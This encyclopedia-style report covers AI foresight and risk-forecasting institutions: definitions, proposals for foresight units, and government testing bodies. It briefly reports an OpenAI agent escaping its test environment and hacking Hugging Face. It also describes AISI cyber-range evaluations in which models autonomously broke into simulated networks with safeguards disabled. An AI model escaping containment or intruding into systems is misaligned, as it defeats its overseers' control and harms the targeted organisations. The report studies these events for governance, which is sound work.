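# Foresight and risk-forecasting institutions for AI policy

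## What foresight and implementation mean in AI policy

Foresight, in government, is organised work on several possible futures that helps officials decide what to do now. Singapore, Canada and the United Kingdom are among the countries that have standing teams for it. Most public bodies that deal with artificial intelligence (AI) work instead on implementation, which means carrying out policy that has already been decided. They write guidance, enforce rules, fund adoption and test models. The best known of these bodies are the AI institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which test the most capable general-purpose systems, or "frontier AI". This leaves a dispute over who should work out what policy a country will need next, and whether anyone can do that well enough to justify the cost.

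An imaginary AI office of forty people illustrates the difference between implementation and foresight. One team must give hospitals guidance on diagnostic software by March. Another has ten days to test a new model before its release, and a third answers companies' questions about a reporting rule that takes effect in the summer. A fourth helps ministries buy AI. Each purchase is sensible by itself because the ministry picks the best system on offer, but that system nearly always comes from one of two foreign companies. In five years the tax service, the benefits office and the emergency call centres may all depend on those two companies' products, and a supplier or a foreign government could then restrict access or raise the price. Nobody in the office has made a mistake, but nobody there is responsible for adding up the contracts and asking what the country would do if the supply stopped.

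*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), by the British Government Office for Science, describes five possible futures. In one, most users rely on systems from two American companies, and a country's access to the best systems depends partly on its geopolitical alignment.

### Foresight, forecasting, horizon scanning and scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* (2025) defines foresight by its tools, such as horizon scanning and scenarios. *Steering AI's Future* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), a paper for the OECD, instead defines it by its purpose, which is to widen the range of developments that officials consider rather than to "get the future right". The paper lists three uses for foresight, none of which requires a probability: noticing change earlier, finding new policy options, and checking whether existing plans would survive different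 conditions.

A forecast states how likely a defined event is by a defined date, so that someone can score it afterwards. Horizon scanning is the regular search for early signs of change that existing plans do not cover. A scenario is an internally consistent account of one possible future, which officials use to test plans rather than to predict what will happen.

The differences are easiest to see when all of them are applied to the same question. Suppose a government wants to know whether AI systems will eventually do most of the research that improves AI, because AI might then improve faster than its regulators have planned for.

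A forecast has to be about something that either happens or does not. METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to question eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. They asked the participants to suppose that AI matches top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027, and then to estimate the probability that AI progress would become more than three times as fast. Eighteen people are too few for their answers to be strong evidence, but the question shows that a forecast requires a condition, a threshold and a probability. The institute returned to the subject with its standing panel in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, because some experts expect AI's contribution to its own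 development to cause an explosion of capabilities.

Narrower questions are easier to score. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists estimated the longest software task, measured by the hours a human expert would need, that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median expert answered 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, up from 1.5 hours at the time of the survey. Anyone can check those forecasts once the year is over. But task length bears only indirectly on the original question, because a system might finish long programming tasks and still be poor at choosing which experiment to run.

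A horizon scanner starts from unusual observations that may be early signs of change, and leaves it to others to estimate probabilities. METR's measurements would once have counted as such a sign. The Government Office for Science reports that the length of software task that leading models complete about half the time rose from roughly four minutes in March 2024 to twelve hours in February 2026. So many people now watch that figure that it is hardly an early sign any more. A less conspicuous sign might be a developer that stops hiring junior researchers or keeps its best model for its own staff.

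Zable and Verhulst (2026), in *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI*, give a worked example from a neighbouring field. They brought together nineteen senior practitioners, asked them which developments in data policy were emerging or under-recognised, set aside whatever reflected one institution's circumstances, and ended with seven signals. One participant's case concerned a navigation app in Taiwan that displayed accurate countdowns for red lights. The company had never seen the official timings, which sit on a protected government network. It had inferred them from drivers' GPS traces, and a rule about who may hold a dataset does nothing about that. Zable and Verhulst attach no probabilities to their signals, and they concede that such groups tend to defer to high-status members and to drift towards whatever is already in the news. (They call their workshops "forecasting studios",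 which gives an idea of how loosely people in this field use the words.)

Scenario writers answer the same question in several ways. In the two slower futures of *AI Scenarios 2030*, AI speeds up AI research without fully automating it. In the two middle ones, AI agents do a large share of the work, with diminishing returns as computing power and good data run short. In the fifth, "Take-Off", automated research sets off rapid recursive improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which do the same in turn. *AI Scenarios 2030* gives no likelihoods for these futures, but an official can check a plan, such as a testing scheme that needs six weeks per model, against all five to see where it would fail. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* offers four futures for similar use.

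Foresight is the wider activity of applying such material to a present choice, such as whether to extend a reporting rule to models that companies use only internally. Usage varies, and Perset and colleagues count expert surveys that produce timelines among the methods of foresight. It is still useful to keep the terms separate, because a forecaster builds up a record of hits and misses and a scenario writer does not. Anyone judging scenario work has to ask whether it improved a decision, which is much harder to establish than a forecaster's accuracy. Scenarios are most useful under deep uncertainty, when experts cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the range of outcomes.

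### Carrying out policy and anticipating it

An official who implements AI policy takes the policy as given and might use an existing test to check whether a model helps a novice break into a network. An official who works on foresight may study the same model but question the policy itself, asking which dangers will need a test that does not yet exist and what legal power the government would need to demand one. The Government Office for Science warns that policies designed for today's world leave a government constantly responding to change.

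One body can do both foresight and implementation. AISI tests models, and it also worked with the Government Office for Science on the 2026 scenarios. The same information often serves both purposes. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor sorts press reports of harm from AI. Perset and colleagues describe it as a tool for tracking events as they happen and for "sentinel" monitoring, the search for faint signs of what may come. They add that a monitor relying only on the media probably gives an incomplete picture.

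Some evidence also supports the idea that good implementation is itself a way of preparing. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports on a Policy Delphi, a survey in rounds designed to bring out expert disagreement, held with 29 European specialists in mid-2024. The specialists broadly agreed that whether AI regulation stays useful will depend more on practical implementation and enforcement than on its technical details or scope. The sample is small. The researchers had invited 203 people, and only two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry. The finding also concerns existing laws. An agency can enforce a law well for years without noticing a danger that the law never covered, as in the example of the imaginary office and its contracts.

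### The Collingridge dilemma

The usual argument for looking ahead goes back to *The Social Control of Technology*, a 1980 book by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) reproduces his statement of the problem. Early in a technology's life, people can still control it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control "has become costly and slow". Winickoff (2023), presenting the OECD's work, described the same choice, between governing earlier, at the risk of misguided rules that hold back innovation, and governing later, when the technology is built in and changing course is expensive. A ministry in the opening example could easily split its purchases between suppliers today, but it could not prove that dependence will do harm. In five years it may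 have that proof, but switching may cost billions.

Although ignorance is the early problem in the dilemma, Collingridge's remedies focus on how easily a society can undo a decision, and none requires an accurate picture of the future. Genus and Stirling, who complain that writers cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of his work, list these remedies. He recommended keeping several options open, preferring technologies in which people can find a mistake quickly and the mistake does little damage, and choosing the option with low fixed costs when nobody knows what a correction would cost.

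Collingridge also had a reason to distrust forecasts, which he called the hedging circle. When energy planners make a high estimate of future demand and build power stations to meet it, consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more energy, and the estimate then appears correct. A government that expects every public service to depend on AI, and subsidises adoption for that reason, could similarly make its own forecast come true.

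In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a review of several decades of environmental and safety regulation, Parson argues that the dilemma is less disabling in practice than its starkest wording implies. Parson treats knowledge and control as conditions that vary separately. Engineers could not reliably calculate the risk of a reactor accident, yet civil nuclear power has a good safety record on the whole, because the danger was concentrated in a small number of facilities with competent operators and several layers of protection. Knowledge was even weaker during the first recombinant DNA experiments, when some biologists feared that modified organisms might spread catastrophically. But control was strong, and research stopped under a moratorium while experts assessed the risk.

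Parson's hard cases are those with a newly discovered mechanism of harm, those where the risk depends on how people and governments react, and those where the technology is too diffuse to define. Parson puts AI in the last group, which now looks half right. The Government Office for Science expects a few large companies to keep dominating the frontier until 2030, which gives governments a short list of firms to watch, much as with reactors. But it also expects many capabilities behind the frontier to become cheap and widely available, and Parson's pessimism holds for those. Parson also concludes that a new way of causing harm predicts trouble better than a new technology does, which is directly useful for horizon scanning.

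### Anticipatory governance

The main academic answer to Collingridge is anticipatory governance. Guston (2014), in *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'*, defines it as a capacity, spread through society, to manage emerging technologies "while such management is still possible". The idea took shape around the US National Nanotechnology Initiative. Its three parts are foresight, public engagement, and integration, which means bringing social questions into the scientific work itself. Guston also replies to critics who objected that nanotechnology was too indistinct to govern, that the public knew almost nothing about it, and that anticipatory governance made its practitioners complicit in scientists' hubris. The first objection applies at least as strongly to AI.

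Governments mostly meet the idea through the OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024), which has five elements:

- guiding values, which governments and innovators should build in from the setting of research agendas onwards;
- strategic intelligence, meaning usable knowledge about where a technology may go and whom it may affect;
- stakeholder engagement, early enough to influence the technology's direction;
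- agile regulation, including trials under a regulator's supervision and rules that officials revise as they learn;
- international co-operation on evidence, standards and norms.

Foresight belongs to the second element. The OECD recommends that officials first scan for weak signals, then diagnose how much concern a technology warrants and whether it is ripe for intervention. After that, they should appraise its risks and possible futures more fully, involving more experts and more of the public. The stated aim is to move from managing risks to "getting ahead" of the technology.

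Perset and colleagues applied the five elements to AI. Their example of strategic intelligence is an OECD expert group that collected 21 possible future benefits of AI, 38 possible risks and 66 possible policy responses, then chose priorities. One priority risk was that governing institutions would fail to keep up with AI. The OECD still uses the framework, and reviewed synthetic biology under the same five headings in *Anticipatory governance for responsible innovation in synthetic biology* (2026). For this report, the framework's weakness is that it lists activities without specifying who must carry them out. A government could therefore be active under all five headings without giving any official a duty to bring unwelcome warnings to a minister.

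### Five tests of foresight capacity

A stricter standard requires a government to combine a mandate, skilled staff, access to information, regular output and a way for that output to inform decisions.

A mandate is an explicit duty to look beyond the current programme, strong enough that staff still carry it out when they are busy. In the imaginary office, someone's job description would include adding up the contracts. Skilled staff understand the technology and can also build a scenario or write a forecasting question that will have a clear answer. These skills take more than awareness training. The Government Office for Science's online masterclass for civil servants takes about two hours a week for three weeks. It may help officials read foresight work better, but it will hardly equip anyone to run a unit.

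Access to information means access to what the public cannot see: purchasing records, results of tests on unreleased models, and companies' plans. Without it, a team has to rely on news reports and has the same blind spots as the incidents monitor. Output has to be regular because AI keeps changing. The British government published its first AI scenarios, which date from 2023, in April 2025 and replaced them in June 2026. By then, according to the Government Office for Science, AI capabilities had "advanced dramatically".

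The last test is whether somebody with the power to act has to receive the work and respond to it. A well-staffed team can fail this test more easily than the others. One way to meet it is to set a trigger, an observable event fixed in advance that starts a review or a planned response. For example, a rule could require the minister to reconsider the purchasing rules within three months if two suppliers come to run more than half of the country's essential public services. *AI Scenarios 2030* has a looser connection to decisions. It encourages departments to use it and offers to help, but it is not a statement of policy.

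Advocates of separate units want a standing team whose main duty is foresight, because they expect deadlines to take priority over foresight when the same people also handle implementation. Others would build foresight into the bodies that already test and regulate AI, which have the technical staff, access to models and legal powers. A third group doubts that anyone can predict AI's development well enough for either arrangement to matter much, and would instead work on response plans, spare capacity and reversible choices that help however AI develops.

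## The case for dedicated AI foresight units

Advocates of a separate foresight unit start from how government offices behave, and only then turn to AI. They come from several countries and parties, but they reason in much the same way:

1. Urgent work crowds out long-range work. Tony Blair, the former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, the former Conservative leader, made this point about Britain. Blair and Hague (2023), in *A New National Purpose*, asked for units dedicated to foresight "to prevent long-term work being deprioritised".
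2. Institutions take years to build. In the Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness*, the European think tank warns that if AI starts to automate its own improvement, governments will have to rely on whatever capacity they already have.
3. AI moves faster than policy cycles. The EU's AI Act took over three years to pass and will be hard to amend, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance*, while the technology changes in months.
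4. So a government must protect some people from daily business and give them the job of looking ahead.

The claim that urgent work crowds out foresight is plausible, but its advocates mostly assert it without evidence. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) offers some historical support. It examines why events such as the Tet Offensive and the September 11th attacks caught leaders unprepared. One cause is that decision makers are busy with current events and neglect whatever seems improbable, as they did with the warnings of a pandemic before Covid-19. But in that case somebody had already looked ahead and written the warnings, and the leaders were short of time. A foresight unit gives its analysts time away from daily business, but the minister who has to read their work is still just as busy.

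A warning is only useful if it leaves enough time to respond, so how far ahead the unit must look depends on how slowly institutions act and how fast the technology changes. Response times vary. Mahmood (2026), in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, thinks the United States could build or refit secure data centres for classified AI work in perhaps eighteen months, half the time the AI Act took. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, the Centre for Future Generations reports that the computing power used to train AI has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At that rate, it grows 64- to 125-fold in three years. A unit that gives three years' notice therefore has to describe systems far beyond anything its staff have tested, and it will often be wrong.

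Slow laws do not by themselves require a new unit either. A government could make its laws easier to amend, or avoid long commitments. Blair and Hague also recommend avoiding long commitments, and warn against "inflexibility discounts", the savings a department makes by signing a longer contract or buying what it could rent. The case for a separate team depends mostly on the claim that existing staff may be able to look ahead but won't do it while they have urgent work.

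### What the new bodies would do

Blair and Hague wanted to put foresight in the Office for Artificial Intelligence, a small part of the British government. Its team would have drawn on fields from computer science to law and crisis response, run scenario exercises with every department, and polled a panel of outside experts. But the office's main job was to oversee the implementation of the National AI Strategy, and the government has since merged it into a policy directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to the office's old web page, this was because AI had become central to the department's wider work. That is a respectable reason for closing a specialist office, but any foresight unit inside it would have had to move.

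Mahmood's plan for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump, also puts the unit inside an existing body. CAISI, the American testing centre, would serve as a "frontier analysis unit" as well as providing technical help to agencies, liaising with industry, and working on standards. American AI companies would send it voluntary, confidential reports on where development is heading. CAISI would advise intelligence agencies on what to find out about foreign projects and issue a quarterly report with a classified annex. The report would go to readers including the national security adviser, the director of national intelligence, the National Energy Dominance Council, cabinet secretaries, and the leaders of the congressional committees on intelligence and China. Mahmood wants Congress to give CAISI $50–100 million a year for all four roles.

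No other proposal is as specific about who would read the work. But it would hardly create a separate unit. The analysts would share an organisation with people who test models and answer companies' requests, and Mahmood says CAISI already has "more missions than people". Unless Congress reserved staff for the quarterly report, it would compete for staff with urgent work, which is the problem a separate team is supposed to solve.

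Policy Exchange, a British think tank, has proposed a more independent body. Its report *Government in the Age of Superintelligence* (de Minckwitz, 2025) argues that the structures of British government do not fit the speed and scope of the change AI is bringing. (Superintelligence usually means AI that far outperforms people at almost everything.) According to City AM's *Government urged to add AI minister to every department*, the plan has two main parts. An Office for Superintelligence, modelled on the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), would give public bodies expert guidance and audit how well prepared the government is. A "superintelligence council" of AI ministers, one in each department, would write rolling five-year and ten-year strategies.

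The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) publishes the official forecasts for the British economy and public finances, independently of ministers. A chancellor may reject them but has to explain why to Parliament. The OBR can also compare its forecasts with what happened, because economists have agreed on what counts as borrowing or national income. An AI office would have no such agreed measures. But an audit of preparedness needs them less, because an auditor could ask the health department what it would do if its main AI supplier withdrew, without first estimating how likely that is.

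In the EU, the Centre for Future Generations focuses more on improving the foresight that officials produce than on creating a new office. It wants them to pair scenario exercises with "specific, quantified projections that can directly inform decision-making". In one of its own scenarios, "Big AI", a few companies dominate because nobody else can afford to compete. Its *AI Preparedness* reports that the cost of training the most advanced models has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and that at this rate the largest training runs will cost over a billion dollars by 2027. A finance ministry could use the scenario to think through dependence on those companies, and the projection to judge how soon European firms would need capital on that scale.

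The Centre for Future Generations' *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, which RAND Europe published in December 2025, finds that awareness of frontier AI is uneven across European governments. It calls for a single high-level study, an "AGI Preparedness Report", led by someone with exceptional political authority and technical credibility. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.) Such a report might get the attention of heads of government once, which most foresight teams don't manage to do, but someone would then have to keep it up to date.

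The American futurist Amy Webb makes the broadest proposal in *A National Office for Strategic Foresight Anchored in Critical Science and Technologies*. She wants the president to create a central office at the start of the next presidential term to serve the whole executive branch, model plausible futures from data, track how fast emerging trends are moving, and train officials. An article in HSToday, a homeland security publication, similarly calls for a US Office of Strategic Foresight to connect short-term responses with longer-term aims. An office with such a broad remit might have little time for AI, but it would be well placed to notice when AI changes something in biology or energy.

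### Allies with different aims

These ideas have supporters with different political views. Hague wrote the foreword to the Policy Exchange report, and City AM lists endorsements from Simon Case, a former head of the civil service, Oliver Dowden, a Conservative former deputy prime minister, and Kanishka Narayan, a Labour MP. In *Tipping Point*, written for the free-market Adam Smith Institute, Axiotes and Bolland do not propose a unit, but they call for more investment in AI companies and for policy to be adapted to superintelligence in advance. The Institute for the Future of Work, in a January 2025 report, recommended a Future of Work Unit at the centre of government, partly so that ministers could respond earlier when technology disrupts employment.

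Mahmood and the Centre for Future Generations want the warnings for different purposes. Mahmood advocates "proactive deregulation", in which the government looks ahead so that it can remove rules before they hold companies back. CAISI would also help to fight foreign regulations such as the AI Act. The Centre worries that the AI Act covers too little, and lists labour disruption and the concentration of power among the issues it leaves out. If a unit found that hospitals and utilities would soon hand much of their work to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), Mahmood's readers would ask which security guidance was delaying adoption. The Centre's European readers would probably ask what happens when the agents fail, and who owns them.

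So the broad support is for having a unit, not for any particular agenda, which affects how long a unit would last. Mahmood wants Congress to write CAISI's role into law so that a later administration cannot dismantle or redirect it, but also wants the law to bar CAISI from diversity, equity and inclusion work. A mandate that follows one party's priorities so closely gives the other party a reason to repeal it. A duty as plain as the OBR's, to report on what is coming and how ready the government is, would give a new government less to object to.

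### Could a small office have foreseen the energy shortage?

Mahmood's most frequent example is the shortage of electricity for American AI data centres. Mahmood argues that a small office could have foreseen the shortage years earlier by tracking the growth of computing power and extending the trend, and that the government could then have begun deregulating sooner.

Mahmood's argument relies mostly on two of the papers he cites. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues described "scaling laws", which show that language models improve in a regular way as developers increase computing power, data and model size. These laws gave companies a reason to spend more. In 2022 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues found that the computing power developers used for training had doubled about every six months since around 2010. Anyone in government could have read both papers, but forecasting electricity demand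 from them takes further assumptions.

An analyst in 2022 could have forecast either a steep rise in the electricity needed for the largest AI training run or almost no rise, depending on how fast they assumed its computing power would grow. If that computing power doubles every six months, it quadruples each year. If chips also do 1.4 times as much work per unit of energy each year, the energy for the run grows by a factor of about 2.9 a year, or nearly seventyfold in four years. But if computing power doubles only every two years, the pace of Moore's law, the old rule of thumb about progress in computer chips, then better chips offset almost all of the growth, and the largest run needs hardly more electricity after four years than at the start.

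Blair and Hague considered both rates in June 2023. They calculated that doubling every six months would give the models of the early 2030s a million times as much computing power, but said this rate was "unlikely to fully hold". They doubted it even though they were writing after the release of ChatGPT, with expert help, in a paper urging the government to take AI far more seriously. Planners had another reason for doubt, because for much of the 2010s more efficient equipment had kept data centres' electricity use fairly flat while their workload grew several times over. Training is also only part of the demand, and an analyst at the start of 2022 could not have used a scaling law to predict how many people would soon be using chatbots every day.

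On that evidence, a sensible official would have taken cheaper steps than ordering dozens of power stations: asking AI companies and utilities for their plans, speeding up grid connections, and setting a trigger, such as a full review if the trend in computing power held for two more years. Faster grid connections would have helped other industries even if AI had stalled. They are also close to what Mahmood has in mind, since removing an obstacle usually costs less than building a power station. Building for the highest estimate would have risked Collingridge's hedging circle.

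Mahmood's example also has a selection problem, because he picked this trend after it had continued. A fair test would list everything a competent office might have extrapolated in 2022 and count how much of it held up. Some expectations about AI failed badly. Blair and Hague recall that around 2018 the consensus put the creative industries among the last that AI would automate. Langan Riekhof and Lin describe a failure closer to Mahmood's method. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek shocked American policymakers with a competitive model, R1, even though US export controls had limited China's access to advanced chips. Observers had assumed that better hardware was always the answer, but DeepSeek's engineers had tailored their software to the chips they could get. An office that mainly tracked computing power would have been inclined to make the same mistake.

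The DeepSeek case also gives some support to a foresight unit. Most AI researchers were not shocked, according to Langan Riekhof and Lin, because Chinese publications, patents and commercial activity had shown the progress as it happened. Policymakers were surprised because they seldom talked to people who followed that work. A small office could have consulted those people and passed on what they knew. In 2022 it could probably also have identified a power shortage as a serious possibility and got some inexpensive preparations started. These benefits are perhaps worth the salaries of a dozen analysts, though they fall well short of reliable prediction.

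### Ignored warnings and duplicated work

Critics of separate units say that ministers ignore them. The criticism has some merit, because the more a government shields its analysts from daily business, the less reason anyone has to invite them when ministers make a decision. The Government Office for Science (2021) studied foresight in government and concluded that there is "no silver bullet". A single unit can improve particular projects, but whether foresight lasts depends on the political and social setting. Leaders can also be surprised by events they were warned about. Langan Riekhof and Lin note that the warning may have come too early or may not have fitted the leaders' agenda.

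Proponents mostly reply that a government can design how analysis reaches decision-makers. Mahmood relies on a fixed timetable and a list of readers. Blair and Hague would have senior civil servants, special advisers and junior ministers take part in the exercises, so that nobody has to persuade them with a document afterwards. They also suggest a trial in which departments must analyse AI's likely effects before a few very expensive, long-lived or irreversible decisions, though they admit that this could turn into box-ticking. Langan Riekhof and Lin propose a permanent "devil's advocate" who would make leaders consider events that seem unlikely. After a surprise, they would have reviewers ask why leaders failed to act and what the consequences were, because inquiries that look only for failures of warning let policymakers escape blame.

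These replies differ in how much they require of the people in charge. Mahmood's readers would receive a report every quarter, but none of them would have to answer it. The OBR model is stronger because a chancellor has to explain a disagreement. Even so, in September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without an OBR forecast. The bond market fell sharply, and ministers dropped most of the cuts within weeks. No market reacts that quickly when a minister ignores a warning about AI, so an AI office would need some other way to deter ministers from ignoring its warnings, such as a published audit or a hearing in Parliament.

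The other common objection, that analysts already do this work, has become harder to answer in Britain. The Government Office for Science has a Technology Insights, Futures and Foresight team, which promotes long-term thinking across government, and the office has already worked with AISI. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) adds that AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre are working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, and that a Prime Minister's AI Taskforce leads the wider effort. Narayan, the minister who announced all this in October 2026, had endorsed the Policy Exchange report a year earlier. Anyone proposing an Office for Superintelligence would now have to justify either giving it some of these tasks or leaving them where they are.

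Webb replies that federal agencies already risk pursuing conflicting goals and repeating one another's strategic work because no central office brings it together. That is a fair answer if the new office can direct the others or replace some of them. Otherwise, it becomes one more office writing about the same trends. Mahmood's plan has this weakness because it would give similar foresight roles to CAISI and the State Department's Bureau of Emerging Threats, which might send overlapping reports to much the same readers.

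Mahmood replies more convincingly that a government can have plenty of analysts and still have nobody responsible for a problem. Chinese companies have been copying the abilities of American models through what the industry calls distillation attacks. American intelligence agencies have the authority to monitor and disrupt the attackers, but according to Mahmood they lack a clear motive and have little contact with the affected companies. The imaginary AI office with its unexamined contracts had the same problem. According to Blair and Hague, the British government's advisory bodies overlooked both the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and its use in those models until ChatGPT was in the headlines.

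Their example dates from before Britain had AISI or any published AI scenarios, so it applies less to the government of 2026. The existing foresight team still lacks the power to inspect departments. They can ignore its advice, whereas the office de Minckwitz proposes would audit them.

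## The case for building foresight into AI testing and regulatory bodies

A government could instead leave foresight to the people who already test and regulate AI models. The main argument for this is that they have early access to test results. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI tested the model from 10 to 13 November 2026, and that it broke into a well-protected simulated company network without human help. OpenAI released the model days later, and AISI published the result on 1 December. Analysts in a separate foresight unit would have had to wait until 1 December for the result unless AISI staff told them sooner.

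Testers may also have more influence, because they can give ministers measurements and because other officials already use their results. Within a day of AISI's announcement, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had told organisations to reassess how well they could withstand an attack. In the EU, the AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and since August 2026 it has had the power to demand access to the most capable ones. However, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) shows how few people it has to evaluate them. A separate foresight unit, without access to models or any legal powers, would have to rely on persuasion. It would also recruit from the same small pool of specialists, which might weaken the testers it depended on for facts.

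### How much warning testing gives

A capability test shows what a model can do under set conditions. By itself it gives little notice, only a few days in the case of GPT-6.2 Astra. The notice is longer if the developer keeps the dangerous abilities behind safeguards, because most attackers then have to wait for a cheaper or less guarded model to catch up. But the length of that wait has to be forecast, because the test doesn't measure it.

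Trend reports should give months of notice. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes how its staff produce one. They estimate how long a hacking task, measured in human experts' time, a model can complete 80% of the time, then fit an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date. In November 2025 they estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 their estimate was 4.7 months. The length would grow nearly threefold in a year at the November rate and nearly sixfold at the February rate, so a planner who relied on the November estimate would have expected models to manage tasks only about half as long as a planner who waited until February would have.

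Thresholds specify which test results call for action. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, for instance, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. In August 2026, the company announced that early tests of GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, could not rule this out. The announcement gave the public a few weeks' notice before the model's release in early September. OpenAI also strengthened the model's safeguards before releasing it. In tests where people try to trick a model into helping with forbidden hacking, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

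This was a fairly successful early warning, but it came from the developer. OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the first tests and chose the response. AISI published its evidence for the Critical rating about three months after GPT-6 Astra's release, though its staff may well have told ministers earlier. Public testers don't always find problems first, because companies can test their models for as long as they like before showing them to anyone.

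Incident reports come later still and are mainly useful for preventing the next case. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anyone who studied how the agent got out of its test environment could look for the same weakness elsewhere. Reports of near misses would give more time, because they describe failures that have not yet hurt anybody. The Cabinet Office announced in October that the British government would look at how to identify and report near misses, possibly under the rules that accompany its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The office warned that a major incident involving AI agents could unfold faster and more widely than the emergencies governments are designed to handle. A reporting rule would have to overcome companies' reluctance to describe embarrassing failures that nobody outside noticed.

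### Did AISI anticipate the cyber results of 2026?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023, at first by questioning chatbots and later with puzzles in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Its hardest tests are cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company. The attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview, made by the American company Anthropic, became the first model to complete all 32.

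| Published in 2026 | Network | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
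| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Testing each model only once can miss later gains in capability. In April, Claude Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a network that includes industrial equipment. The May results show that a later version of the same model succeeded within weeks, with no new product launch to alert outside observers.

AISI meant Zero Energy to be much harder than its earlier ranges. It had deliberately left a weak route for models to find in those ranges, but left none in this one. AISI built Zero Energy with a security firm, SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models found routes its staff had not planned. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their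 own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists reasons for caution. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave them more initial access than it intended. The network had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders, so the test does not show whether the models could have escaped detection. That gap matters because Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of the older of the two models, found that GPT-6 Astra was hardly better at evasion than GPT-5.6 Sol (52% against 51%) and could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The two evaluators used different targets, and both may be right, but a minister who read only one evaluation would have formed a view of the danger that depended on which one it was.

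AISI foresaw the direction of events in 2026 but not their speed. In April it wrote that networks without defences would soon be too easy for tests to tell the best models apart, and that it would build hardened ones. It was right and acted on its prediction, which most foresight teams have not done. But the models beat the hardened range the first time AISI used it. After the December results, Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, admitted that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

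The trend line also failed to predict the pace of progress. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released by Anthropic in late September 2025, had an 80% success rate on hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In May 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview, with the same limit on the amount of text it could process, had succeeded in every attempt at the six tasks that take eight hours or more. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours requires about five doublings, which would have taken 39 months at the rate AISI estimated in November and 23 months at the rate it estimated in February. It took about eight months. The comparison is rough, because it relies on only six tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the strongest model of its time. Still, AISI staff say that the newest models substantially exceeded both trends. They describe the curve as neither a prediction nor a fixed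 law, and say that nobody can use their evidence to determine when AI will reach a particular threshold.

So AISI mostly measured the change, though it did so early and well. But it still has to do some forecasting. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. At the February rate, the length of task that models can manage doubles in about that time, so AISI has to design each new network for models that do not exist when the work begins. According to Thesis9, the institute has repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards this year. Forecasters whose predictions are scored learn to correct errors that are consistently in one direction. That is a good reason to employ a few forecasters at AISI, where they could see the results as they come in, and a weaker reason to employ them elsewhere.

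### The EU's scientific panel

The EU has written a route for warnings into law. Article 68 of the AI Act set up a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, whom the European Commission appointed in June 2026 for two years. Under Article 90 the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) sets out how this works:

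1. The panel must have reason to suspect either that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities in question if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it.
2. A simple majority approves the alert, which has to give reasons and relevant facts and name a contact at the company.
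3. The Commission may then demand documents, evaluate the model or request changes. It can also designate the model as a systemic risk, which gives the company further duties, such as reporting serious incidents.

The panel can also ask for information before it decides on an alert. A third of the members, or 20 people on a full panel, must support the request, and the AI Office may refuse it.

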